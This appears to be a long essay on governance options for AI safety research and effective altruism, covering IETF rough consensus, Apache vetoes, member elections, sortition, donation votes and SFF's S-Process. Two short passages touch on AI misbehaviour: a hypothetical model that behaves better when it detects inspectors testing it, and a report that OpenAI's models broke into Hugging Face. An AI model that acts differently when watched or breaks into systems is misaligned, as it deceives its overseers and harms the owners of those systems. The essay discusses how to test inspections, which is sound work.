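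Lazy consensus works because software projects keep every earlier version of their code. *Consensus-based Democracy*, a guide for people who run open source projects, notes that programmers can easily undo most decisions, so they lose little by wrongly assuming that everyone agrees. But people are slightly more reluctant to reverse a change than to stop it beforehand, which gives an advantage to anyone who pushes controversial changes through quickly. Reversing a change also gets harder once other code depends on it. Apache projects that require a review before each change cannot use lazy consensus for code.

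The technical reason for an Apache veto might be that a change would open a security hole or slow the program down. The Apache Software Foundation suggests that someone who dislikes an idea but "can't find any rational justification" vote −0.5 instead. Only people with a binding vote, generally the members of a project's management committee, can veto, so Apache listens to everybody but lets far fewer people block a decision than the IETF does.

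Apache's veto is also stronger than an objection at the IETF, because no chair can find it outweighed. Nobody at Apache has to judge whether the reason is good enough to stop the change, but a stubborn programmer with a weak technical argument can hold it up indefinitely. *Consensus-based Democracy* argues that a veto is unlikely to last against a clear majority, and that either the person will back down or the group will weaken the rule. If an Apache project stops making progress, the foundation's board can intervene without everyone's agreement.

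### What AI safety researchers could use

AI safety research seems well suited to decisions by argument. Much of the work is finding out why a method fails, and a student who notices that a test measures the wrong thing is as right as the head of a laboratory would be. The relevant knowledge is also spread across companies, universities and governments, so a single head would have to rule on many subjects that other people understand better. Since the community has no membership list, a vote would have the same problem as at the IETF. One large AI company could outnumber the independent researchers on any question by asking its staff to vote.

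The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to encourage AI companies to inspect each other. Suppose a group is writing a standard for these inspections, and a researcher objects that a model might behave better than usual when it detects that inspectors are testing it. The group would have to change the inspection or explain why it is still worth having, even if it had a hundred signatures from respected colleagues.

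The group could also test the inspection by training a current model to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether inspectors who had not been told about the fault found it. This is about as close as AI safety research comes to running code. The trial would let the group settle part of the dispute without relying on anybody's reputation, and even a large majority would find it hard to explain away a failed trial.

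But many disputes are about systems that don't exist yet. If the researcher objects that the inspection will fail on a model much more capable than today's, nobody can test that now. The chair can't reasonably rule the objection irrelevant. She could rule that other concerns outweigh it, but she would be comparing harms that nobody has measured. If she lets it stand, people could use the same objection to block almost any inspection standard. Her ruling would depend largely on her own forecast of how AI will develop, and rough consensus is meant to avoid that sort of personal authority.

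Delay is also less neutral in AI safety than at the IETF. When an IETF group puts off a new protocol, people can usually keep using the old one. If AI safety researchers put off an inspection standard, companies may keep releasing models with no common inspection, so those who never wanted a standard get their way by prolonging the argument.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two researchers may agree on how a dataset would help attackers and defenders and still disagree about whether to publish it, because they care about different people or different risks. IETF groups have written guidance that gives priority to end users' interests in such conflicts. AI safety researchers have not agreed on anything comparable. They also have no charters defining which group may decide what, so a chair could not complete the first step of the procedure.

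A group can also answer every objection and still be wrong if nobody present has noticed the mistake. Salz warns that competent engineers who do not know the internet's history can reach "good working group consensus about a bad design". The IETF can assign such groups an experienced adviser, and a steering group reviews the finished standards. AI safety researchers who read the same forums and learned from the same few people could easily share a blind spot. They would need to seek objections from outsiders, as IETF groups often do by recruiting extra experts.

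### The chair's power

Although the IETF rejects rule by one person, its chairs seem to have that power, because only the chair can declare consensus and can do so over a hundred objectors. The chair also decides which objections are trivial, who has engaged with the question and whether new information is important enough to reopen it. Resnick accepts that rough consensus "relies heavily on the good judgement of the consensus caller".

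The IETF requires the chair to justify how she uses this power. She has to publish her reasons and face appeals. Under the August draft, she should also let another chair, or the area director who supervises the group, handle any proposal of her own. Her objections get no extra weight. She can hold another round if the first one fails, but she cannot keep repeating it to wear the objectors down. She also keeps her post only as long as the area director wants her there.

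These limits make her a good deal weaker than a single head such as Habryka, who could rule on a dispute of his own. She can refuse to declare consensus, but she can't put her preferred design in place of the group's. She also has a milder way of dealing with someone who never stops arguing. Nottingham and Resnick advise chairs not to guess at motives, since an accusation of bad faith is rarely provable. A chair can ask people not to repeat a well-worn argument, and can set aside an objection that the group has already answered, without deciding whether the person is sincere. (If the problem is someone's conduct, the IETF has a separate procedure.)

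However, the duty to give reasons does not cover objections that the chair sets aside without further discussion because they are, for example, trivial, poorly described or already answered. A biased chair could treat an awkward objection as one of these. The objector could still appeal, but would have no written reasoning to challenge.

AI safety researchers would also have trouble finding chairs. A chair needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether an answer is good, and in a small field most people with that knowledge have already taken a side or work for an organisation with an interest in the result. The IETF's area directors approve its chairs, and a nominating committee picks the area directors. AI safety researchers have no such body, and they could not choose their first chair by rough consensus, because a chair has to declare it.

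## The case for elected leaders and member control

AI safety researchers could elect their first chair without anyone having to declare a consensus about the appointment, but they would have to agree on who could vote. People have argued about this for years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective altruists long funded and staffed much of AI safety research. They share forums, conferences and a few large funders, but have no constitution.

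### Researchers who fear their funders

The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp went through 28 versions of a paper criticising how people study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, the December 2021 post announcing it, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Many of them were senior scholars, who said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could cost people their funding. Others thanked the two for speaking up but did not want their names linked to the arguments.

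Cremer worries mainly that concentrated power harms a group's judgement. Funders rely partly on the researchers they pay to tell them when a strategy is failing. If those researchers keep quiet to protect their grants, the funders hear mostly agreement and grow more confident, even if nobody means any harm. Cremer considers it "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst" to let a handful of donors and their advisers direct a whole field.

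Several funders replied under the post that they were glad to see the paper. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to pay for more work of this kind. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that anyone who had predicted anger there did not speak for it. Cremer had said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. But researchers who are wrongly afraid also keep quiet, and a public promise may not reassure them much, since rejected applicants can rarely tell why they were turned down.

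The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Cremer's essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes a Halloween party just before the collapse where effective altruists joked about dressing up as a crypto crash. She calls this sort of ignorance "epistemic risk", the danger of a harm that people could have avoided by knowing more.

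Milan Griffes (2023) posted a link to the essay, and in the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that finding out more takes effort. Investors with billions at stake, such as Sequoia and SoftBank, had examined FTX and missed the problem, so he found it odd to expect grant recipients to do better. Griffes answered that those investors were rushing to close deals, while prominent effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit accepted that people who worked with him might have been better able to judge him, but said this was not a criticism of ordinary members at a party.

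If Kulveit is right, FTX is weak evidence for giving ordinary members a vote, since they knew less than the insiders. Cremer, who posts on the EA Forum as CarlaZoeC, agrees that FTX did not prove her reforms right, but thinks they would have reduced the risk, because someone might have blown the whistle, or more cautious people might have had a say in whether to take the money.

### Collective grants within five years

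Cremer had written a list of reforms, *EA Structural Reforms*, after funders said they wanted to support criticism. It separates changes she was fairly sure about from ones that needed more study. Among the first group is a plan for effective altruists to make funding decisions collectively within five years:

- They would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area, and distribute the pots by different collective methods to compare them.
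- At the same time, randomly selected members would evaluate the decisions of one existing grant committee.
- Every method would have a deliberation phase, in which people collect and weigh arguments in public, followed by a vote.
- Experts on the subject would always take part, with appropriate weight. Some decisions might go to experts and a random sample of members, others to any member or even to outsiders.

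The vote could be by simple majority or by a method such as quadratic voting, which gives each person a fixed budget of points. Casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² points, so three votes use nine. People can show that they care strongly about one question, but they have to give up a lot of influence on others to do so.

Cremer also wanted each organisation to halve its reliance on the movement's own funders within five years, which would weaken those funders without a vote. She suggested a yearly forum of concerns, where members would vote on which were most pressing. A central organisation would promise in advance to address the top few, though it would keep its power to make decisions.

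Her most radical proposal was that directors and chief executives should no longer make strategic, funding and hiring decisions. It is on the list of ideas that needed more study, and she later said she had never wanted people to democratise every procedure.

The random review would be easy to try in AI safety because a funder could run it without giving up any control. It would show how often informed members disagree with the grantmakers, but not who was right, since it may be years before anyone knows whether an AI safety grant helped.

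Cremer told critics to read the research on group reasoning before dismissing collective decisions, and pointed them to the political theorist Hélène Landemore and a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, people use different methods to look for the best solution to a problem. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points, so a more varied group can do better. But everyone in the model wants the same thing and recognises a better solution when they see it. People voting on AI safety grants might not recognise a better project, and some would be hoping to receive a grant themselves.

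After meeting MacAskill, Cremer emailed him steps for collecting data and testing prototypes, and offered to advise whoever ran the project. MacAskill said he was busy and would pass it on to his team, and she heard nothing more. According to *How democratic is effective altruism really*, she concluded that she had been "entirely unsuccessful in inspiring EAs to implement any of my suggestions".

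### An association for the shared parts

The philosopher Michael Plant proposed a narrower change in 2023. He would let donors control their own money and members control only the institutions that everybody uses. He suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and its discussion site, the EA Forum, become a society whose members pay a fee and elect its officers, like the American Philosophical Association.

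Plant compares the movement to a bicycle wheel. People at different points on the rim may have little to do with each other, but they all depend on the hub, which includes the conferences and the forum. A rival conference is not much use while everyone goes to the first one, so members can't easily leave if they dislike how CEA runs it. Plant therefore thinks that the more central an institution is, the more widely people should share control of it. He guesses that philosophers accept their association because they elect its leaders, it controls little money, and it doesn't take sides in their debates.

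He also argues that an elected CEA could speak for effective altruists, which it can't do now. AI safety researchers also lack a body that can speak for them as a group, since the people who draft a joint letter speak only for those who sign it.

Critics replied that the donors would still be in charge. If members voted for a conference that the main funder disliked, the funder could pay someone else to run a different one. EA Norway, a national group, had paying members and an elected board, but its director from 2018 to 2021 recalled that fees roughly covered the cost of the annual meeting and that most of the group's money came from a CEA grant. The board found private donors to fund her salary, so that if it ever rejected CEA's conditions, it could return the rest of the grant and still have one employee. It never rejected them, though it told CEA openly when it disagreed and pushed for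 some changes. An elected body may therefore keep some independence without being self-supporting, as long as it can survive losing its largest grant.

Another critic pointed out that elections might centralise the movement further, because an elected CEA would have a stronger claim to lead. Plant answered that CEA already had the leading role and lacked only legitimacy. This is a fair reply about CEA, but AI safety researchers have no equivalent body. If they set one up and elected its leaders, they would create a new central power.

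### The 2025 debate

In *Debate Poll*, posted during the EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025), Joseph_Chu (2025) asked whether effective altruists should elect some of their leaders. He pointed out that charitable clubs such as Rotary and Lions already do this. Members could set up a separate society or fill reserved seats at CEA.

Chu wanted only to gauge interest, and deliberately left open whether the elected posts would be existing or new ones. A user called calebp complained that it was hard to deny that some possible organisation should hold elections, but he struggled to think of an existing post that members should fill. Even if a large majority had voted yes, CEA would not have learned which post to put to a vote.

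James Herbert, who works for EA Netherlands, had a more specific plan. The members of each national group would meet in a general assembly and elect a board, which would hire the staff. National groups would also send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. *It's not mentioned but there are no democratic elements in EA* makes a similar proposal, modelled on the association of Dutch municipalities, and gives a financial reason for it. Most national groups got nearly all their money from CEA, which got nearly all its money from one Open Philanthropy programme focused on the long-term future. That gave the groups a reason to recruit people for long-term causes ahead of global health or animal welfare.

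Another participant, Daniel Friedrich, had moderately opposed elections but came to like the idea of delegates, who would probably know more than the average voter. He doubted that most members would spend more than 30 minutes choosing a candidate. A user called Jason suggested that members could elect a committee to interview the finalists.

Julia Wise, a longtime CEA employee, reported that members of the Nordic groups are expected to travel to one annual meeting to vote in elections, which tests their commitment but favours those who live nearby. She also noticed that the elected community contacts she talked to had often been in the job for less than a year and so had little experience. According to one forum user, members in Germany took much less interest in national strategy than in their city groups or the international forum.

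GideonF, who opposed elections, suggested giving members a way to remove leaders instead. People who had attended two major conferences, or had worked for certain organisations, could petition against a leader, who would have to step down if a supermajority agreed. On LessWrong, this would have let users remove Habryka without agreeing on a replacement. They would still have needed a list of who could sign.

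### Twenty hours each

In the same debate, John Huang argued that elections waste people's time and reward candidates for campaigning. He preferred sortition, with 10 to 25 randomly selected members acting as a hiring panel. They would read applications, interview candidates, choose a leader, set the term length and review the leader's performance every year.

Huang compares an election with a panel that takes the same total time. If 100 members each spend two hours on an election, they use 200 hours, and nobody gets far beyond the candidates' own statements. Ten panellists could instead spend 20 hours each and check references and ask follow-up questions, which someone with two hours can't do, however many others vote. Huang considers the panel as democratic as an election because every member has an equal chance of a place on it.

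Huang claims that sortition makes decisions better "by orders of magnitude", but gives no evidence. The calculation also assumes that people who are drawn will agree to serve. Researchers with urgent work might refuse 20 hours of interviews, leaving a panel of those with time to spare. A small panel can also be unrepresentative by chance. If 60 per cent of a large community favour a candidate, a random panel of 11 will start with a majority against that candidate about a quarter of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15 per cent of the time. Huang would probably answer that panellists are supposed to change their minds as they learn more. Still, members who lose because of the draw may be less willing to accept the result than if everyone had voted.

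Sortition, or choosing people by lot, does make it harder to pack a vote. In an election where each seat goes to a simple majority, a group that recruits 51 per cent of the voters wins every seat. On a random panel the same group gets about half the places, and it can't know beforehand whom to coach or bribe. But the organisers still need a list of members to draw from.

### Who would get a vote

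Many of the objections to member control depend on this list. Where votes decide how to spend money, the argument runs as follows:

1. A vote over a large sum attracts people who want the money for themselves or for a cause of their own.
2. The organisers therefore need a test of who belongs to the community.
3. If the test is easy, people who only want the money can pass it. If it is hard, it excludes people with a fair claim to vote.
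4. No test is strict enough to keep out the first group and loose enough to admit the second.
5. So there is no fair electorate for such a vote.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, came to roughly this conclusion in early 2023. He had seriously considered Cremer's proposal, partly because he doesn't like being responsible for the decisions himself. He asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, how to define the electorate. Rosenstein was not hostile to the idea, having since started an organisation called One Project, whose members had come to believe that sortition was the best form of government. He told Moskovitz that it was effectively impossible to do well unless the voters were the residents of a particular place or the whole world's population.

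Moskovitz could not think of another method that seemed safe from corruption or from people recruiting blocks of voters. He didn't think a membership fee would be enough when large sums were at stake. He said the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, had narrowly escaped a hostile takeover in San Francisco in 2015 by people whose aims he supported. He also asked what an effective altruist was supposed to believe. If the test required people to care about future generations, or about shrimp, whoever wrote it would already have settled much of what the members were meant to vote on.

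He later agreed that his research had been shallow. People had suggested weighting votes by forum karma. Moskovitz thought such rules made a vote more trustworthy by making it less democratic, and that "if you walk all the way along that path you get to institutions". He was open to smaller changes, such as an appeals board for complaints about retaliation or conflicts of interest.

In the 2025 debate, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised the problem of deciding who gets to vote. Jason replied that ordinary associations solve it all the time. The US Chess Federation admits anyone who pays and isn't banned, and nobody worries about outsiders taking it over. Some self-governing churches face a greater risk of takeover, so they may ask new members to attend a few classes, sign a statement of principles and talk to a group leader. Effective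 altruists could check forum karma or conference attendance. Jason agreed that the problem is hard when an organisation spends large donations, but thought it much easier otherwise.

This is a good defence of Plant's association, which would not control donors' money. It works less well for AI safety, where a decision can be worth a lot to a company even if no grant depends on it. Suppose an association of researchers charged $50 a year and voted on a standard for inspecting AI models. A company that wanted a weak standard could enrol a thousand employees for $50,000. The association could limit how many votes the employees of one company cast, much as Friedrich suggested allotting votes by region, but it would then have to decide how many votes each company should get.

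The Alignment Forum already has a list of members, but its administrators choose whom to admit. If the members elected the administrators, the administrators would be choosing their own voters.

### Votes with real money

EA Forum users voted on donations every year from 2023 to 2025. In the first Donation Election, 341 people distributed $34,856. In 2024, 485 people voted, according to *2024 donation election results*. Turnout fell to 314 in 2025, and *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reported payments totaling about $15,200. Coefficient Giving committed about 23,000 times as much to its AI safety work that year.

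The organisers used a simple rule to decide who could vote. *Giving season 2025 announcement* limited the vote to people who already had a forum account when it was published, so nobody could create accounts to get extra votes. *Donation Election 2025* let users campaign by argument but warned that voting from two accounts could get them banned. The organisers would watch for large groups voting for their own organisations, and could cancel suspicious votes. A fair result therefore depended partly on organisers whom the voters had not elected.

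No organisation working mainly on AI won a share in any of the three years. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, started with the second-highest number of points but was the last candidate eliminated before the final three, because points from eliminated candidates moved to their supporters' other choices. In 2024 PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, was the first choice of 43 voters, compared with 36 and 32 for two of the winners. But only 166 voters ranked it at all, against about 250 for each winner, and ten of the 44 people who ranked every charity put it last. A funder who relied on this method would tend to pass over projects that divide people, as many ambitious AI safety projects do.

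Manifund ran a larger trial in August 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Each participant got $100 to direct to community projects, and up to $700 more for things like organising a local group, working for an effective altruist organisation or having 100 karma, according to *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*. These allocations made up half the money, and the rest went on matching grants, which rewarded projects with many supporters. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants.

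A project's share of the matching money was proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A single $400 donation gave a project a weight of 400, while $100 from each of four people gave it a weight of (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)², or 1,600. The formula therefore favours broad support, but it also rewards a donor who can pose as several people.

When a forum user asked what would stop someone from opening a hundred accounts, the organiser said he would rely mostly on self-reporting, with perhaps a quick check that people existed. He trusted the community, the sums were small, and nobody could withdraw the money for personal use, though participants could direct it to projects they worked on. The allocations were first come, first served, and one couple had to share a single $600 allocation because the money ran out before the other partner could claim any.

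These trials show that a few hundred people will take part in such votes and that organisers can run them cheaply. They provide little evidence on whether anyone would try to capture a vote over $100 million. Cremer's plan to start with small pots has the same weakness, because a method that looks safe with small pots may fail once there is enough money to be worth stealing. Her trials would be more informative if the pots grew in stages and the organisers paid people to try to rig the vote.

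### Whose interests count

Even if a movement could list its members perfectly, they might be the wrong people to vote. A country's voters live under its laws, but most of the people effective altruists try to help are outside the movement. In *dancer's shortform*, a forum user called dancer wrote that "the EA community does not purport to serve the EA community", since it aims to help all present and future sentient beings. The same user thought it absurd for an intern at a charity to have as much say as a founding director in choosing its head.

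If people deserve a vote because a decision affects them, the families who sleep under donated mosquito nets have a stronger claim to one than the effective altruists who pay for the nets. A similar argument applies to AI safety, because researchers' mistakes could harm people who have never heard of them. On this view, letting members elect their leaders would spread power within a small group without giving any to the people the group is supposed to protect.

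The objection counts against the view that members have a right to govern, but less against Cremer's argument that a wider group would make better decisions on other people's behalf. A hospital's nurses may have no special right to run it, but a director who never hears from them will probably run it worse. It is a separate question whether the nurses need a vote or only a safe way to complain. GideonF thought varied expert panels and more careful hiring would bring in different views better than elections, which often reward popularity.

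Cremer, who doesn't consider herself an effective altruist, also thinks that if effective altruists claim to manage risks for all of humanity, outsiders are entitled to an explanation of who influences the funding and why the movement's way of deciding is more trustworthy than the alternatives.

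## The case for independent organisations with no common government

In 2023, William MacAskill described effective altruism as a movement with nobody in charge, and on balance he thought it should become even less centralised. Separate organisations made their own plans, donors chose what to fund, and anyone who thought a project was poor could start a rival. In AI safety, a researcher who dislikes one funder's decision can likewise go to another, and nobody has to decide for the whole field who was right.

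### How a movement without a head decides

MacAskill calls the arrangement a do-ocracy, in which people who want something done do it themselves, provided they consider how it affects everyone else. For example, Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was doing a poor job with some student groups, so they set up their own organisation to support those groups. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for it. Another group thought 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, was missing important things and founded a competitor, which 80,000 Hours encouraged.

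He assessed several kinds of centralisation separately. Ownership was very decentralised, since nobody had a trademark on "effective altruism". The flow of information was fairly decentralised, and so was membership, because anyone could claim to belong. He put decision-making power and culture in the middle. One funder supplied around 70 per cent of the money for building the movement, but the organisations it funded had their own boards and chief executives.

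MacAskill takes seriously several arguments for more central control. A dishonest member or a leak of dangerous information can hurt everyone, and outsiders tend to blame the whole movement for what one organisation does. Charities also lack prices that would show which services people want most. And it is easier to decentralise a movement later than to centralise one.

On the other side, he argues that people on the spot know more about their own country or subject, that competition improves organisations, and that a movement with strong central figures may never get past their early mistakes. He gives most weight to the practical problem that a central body could not tax anyone, and that people it shut out could carry on under the same name. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could set up a government for AI safety research, but it does not show that the researchers would be worse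 off with one.

The argument from competition also has a weak point. Unlike a bakery's customers, the students who use a charity's services don't pay for them, so a bad charity loses out only if its funder notices. Abele and Aung could compete with CEA because CEA's funder was willing to support them too. If it had refused, they would have needed another large donor, and there were few.

MacAskill suggests academic philosophy as a model, where individuals offer services without any vote and others take them up if they are useful. The philosopher Brian Leiter started the most influential ranking of graduate programmes by himself. Two others built a job board that philosophers now use instead of the one their professional association used to run. MacAskill would like to see more such services in effective altruism, including agreed definitions of key terms, which he thinks AI safety needs even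 more than effective altruism does.

### What has changed since 2023

Some of the decentralising he hoped for has happened. In 2023 most of the movement's central projects belonged to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, and he expected about half of them to leave. By 2025 at least two, CEA and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were receiving grants through their own companies, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

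AI safety funding has become less concentrated, though one funder still dominates it. Manifund's list for 2025 adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave 72 per cent. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 54 per cent, and the other funders together expect to give about $850 million, up from less than $160 million in 2025. These figures are partly guesses, and the 2026 ones are plans.

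The number of funders overstates the number of independent donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, which expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving can apply to SFF or Lightcone Commons, where different people will judge the work, but some of the money still comes from Moskovitz.

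The second-largest funder on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It expects to give $250 million in 2026, but AI safety researchers have no way to apply.

Much more money may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 60 times what all thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

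Hundreds of newly rich donors would spread decisions more widely than any reform of Coefficient Giving could. But they would all have made their money from the same company, and the value of their gifts would rise and fall with its share price. Stan (2026) pointed out the same problem in September in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Her example was Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public.

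Some funders already try to stay independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

### Whose money it is

In early 2023, a critic on the EA Forum objected to Cremer's plan for collective grants on the grounds that the community does not own its donors' money. The critic argued that a donor may ask members for advice, or pay for their conferences, without owing them control of a fortune. The critic then asked how members could get control if the donor refused. They could all turn down his grants, but dozens or hundreds of people would have to risk their jobs. The boycott would also frighten off new donors, and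 members would have to decide whether to turn away a newcomer who wanted to fund good work in the ordinary way.

The same critic thought that Open Philanthropy's leaders knew more about the important questions than almost any panel of members would, so collective control would probably make its grants worse. He was more willing to give members a say over funds that a community organisation raises from the public.

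Alexander Berger, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, distinguished two reasons for sharing control. If people have a right to a say over large fortunes, he argued, that right belongs to the whole public, and a self-selected movement has no special claim to it. If the aim is better decisions, a donor can consult more people without holding a vote. Moskovitz asked reformers who wanted to begin with a small trial why they needed his approval when they could raise the money and run it themselves.

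Habryka disagreed about ownership, for a reason that doesn't depend on democracy. He argued that many people in the movement had made an informal trade. Some earned money while others gave up lucrative careers to do the work, trusting that the earners would later pay for what both groups cared about. The earners can back out at any time and keep the money, leaving the others with no way to recover the years they spent. He concluded that the people who did the work have a real claim on part of the funds.

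His own organisation, Lightcone, paid staff 30 per cent less than it thought they could earn in industry, which he regarded as a rough way of splitting the sacrifice between worker and donor. He wanted control of the rest of the money to depend on how much good each person had already done, which he expected to be very unequal, and not on a vote of the members.

Habryka admitted that many donors never thought they were making such a trade, and it is hard to hold them to a bargain they did not know about. Somebody would also have to measure how much good each researcher had done, and AI safety researchers disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about grants. His proposal would therefore move the argument from who should control the money to who should measure the good done.

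### Lending out judgement

A donor can let other people choose grants and still own the money. In regranting, the donor gives each of several people a budget for projects they think are good. SFF has about 40 regranters, whom it calls Speculators. Each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

How much power regranters have depends on the detailed terms of their programme. Before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund ran a large regranting programme, which some effective altruists cited as proof that control of the money was not limited to a few people. Others replied that the fund could veto any grant, even one from a regranter's own budget, so regranters could influence where the money went but did not control it.

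For its main rounds SFF uses a more elaborate method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly like this:

1. Tallinn picks people he thinks would judge grants well. In at least one earlier round, he chose the final group partly at random. They become recommenders, and they vote on one another's conflicts of interest.
2. For each applicant, a recommender states how much good the first dollar would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. The value can never rise as the applicant gets more.
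3. The recommenders read each other's notes, argue about the cases where they differ most, and revise their numbers.
4. The funder states in the same way how much he values each further dollar that a given recommender directs.
5. An algorithm hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, who passes it to the applicant that he or she currently values most. The algorithm then updates all the values.
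6. The funder can make final adjustments.

### Two recommenders and three grantees

Suppose a donor has $400,000 to give in blocks of $100,000 and appoints two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The table shows how much each of them values the first, second and third block that each grantee receives, whoever provides it. Only comparisons within a column matter, so Ana would gain nothing by doubling all her numbers.

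| Grantee | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing lab | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 5, 2 |
| Theory group | 8, 7, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 4, 1 |

The donor trusts Ana a little more than Ben. He assigns values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 to the blocks she directs, and 9, 5, 3 and 1 to the blocks Ben directs.

The first block goes through Ana, because the donor values her first block at 10 and Ben's at 9, and she gives it to the lab. The second goes through Ben, because the donor values his first block at 9 and Ana's second at 8. Ben likes the lab best, but it already has a block and he values its next one at only 5, so he chooses the course, which he values at 7. The third and fourth blocks go through Ana, who gives both to the theory group. The theory group ends up with $200,000, while the lab and the course get $100,000 each.

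The theory group therefore gets the most money even though Ben thinks it is worthless. If both recommenders had to approve each grant, it would have got nothing. If the donor had added their scores together, the lab would have received two blocks and the other two organisations would have received one each. The S-Process produces the same split if the donor trusts Ana and Ben equally and they take turns, because Ben then directs the last block and gives it to the lab.

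Recommenders can sometimes gain by lying. In the version with equal trust, suppose Ana pretends the lab is worthless. She gives her first block to the theory group, Ben funds the lab, she gives her second block to the theory group too, and Ben gives his last block to the course. By Ana's true values, the result is worth 28 instead of 27, while Ben's total falls from 21 to 16. However, she would have to keep up the pretence in discussions with Ben, which makes the lie harder in practice.

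### How independent the recommenders are

The 2025 round suggests that in practice, too, one group's enthusiasm is often enough to get a project funded. SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. About a third of the 88 recommended grants got all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the three freedom recommenders and nothing from the fairness ones. Giving nothing doesn't necessarily mean that recommenders disliked a project, since someone else may already have given enough. Letting one group's support secure funding is an advantage over the donation votes on the EA Forum, where projects that divided people tended to lose.

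Tallinn still had a great deal of influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but the three freedom recommenders directed $14 million and the three fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The gap reflects both how much Tallinn trusted each recommender and how the recommenders valued the applicants. Manifund reports that in 2026 the company that organises the grants also declined to process some applications that recommenders wanted to fund.

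Separate recommenders may also think alike. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in an earlier $9.6 million round, praised the other recommenders' honesty but found that most of the money went to organisations with openly effective altruist branding, although SFF has no formal link to the movement. The recommenders knew many of the same people and shared ideas about what counted as useful work. He also noticed that applicants did better if they asked for more. By default, the software set the value of each additional dollar to fall linearly, reaching zero at the last dollar an applicant could use. The 500,000th dollar was therefore worth half as much as the first for an applicant who could use $1 million, but nothing for one who could use only $100,000.

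SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, so a rejected applicant who reapplies may be judged by different people. But two of the nine recommenders it named for 2025, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, are also among the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons. Starting a new fund doesn't increase the limited number of people who can judge AI safety work.

### Leaders nobody appointed

In the early 1970s Jo Freeman, an activist in the American women's liberation movement, wrote an essay about groups that refused to have leaders. She argued that a group of any size soon acquires a structure, whether or not its members want one. Friends talk between meetings, agree on what to do and persuade the rest, even if they aren't plotting anything. But newcomers can't see how the group makes decisions, and members can't vote these friends out because they hold no office. Journalists also want someone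 to quote, so they turn a few members into stars. The other members resent these stars but can't replace them, because the group never chose them.

Freeman thought informal groups could work when they were small, they had a definite task and their members were much alike. She thought larger groups should give specific jobs to specific people, make those people answer to the group and rotate the jobs.

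MacAskill's description of effective altruism contains much of what she warned about. He listed 17 people, including himself, as senior figures, and said it was not wholly clear who counted. All of them had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior posts at Effective Ventures. About 30 core people usually met once a year. He acknowledged that when something went wrong, it had often been nobody's job to prevent it. He proposed that the central organisations say clearly and repeatedly what they were and were not responsible for. This would help newcomers see the structure but would not let them change it.

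A LessWrong essay from 2026 applied Freeman's argument to AI safety. Its author named three informal centres of power:

- Coefficient Giving has a position of power, whether it wants one or not, because it supplies more than half the money.
- Anthropic shapes what many people think about AI safety, and the research it does or endorses becomes popular. A job there counts as a badge of legitimacy, and turning one down to do something else counts for even more.
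- Constellation, a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office, brings together people from Redwood Research, the testing organisation METR, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving. Many people told the author that this crowd seemed to control which ideas were fashionable and whom others took seriously.

The author thought they had mostly earned their influence through good work and did not accuse any of them of scheming, but objected that the community had never granted them this power and so could not take it back. With more money on the way from Anthropic, the author wanted the community to have explicit, formal leaders before a bad one took over.

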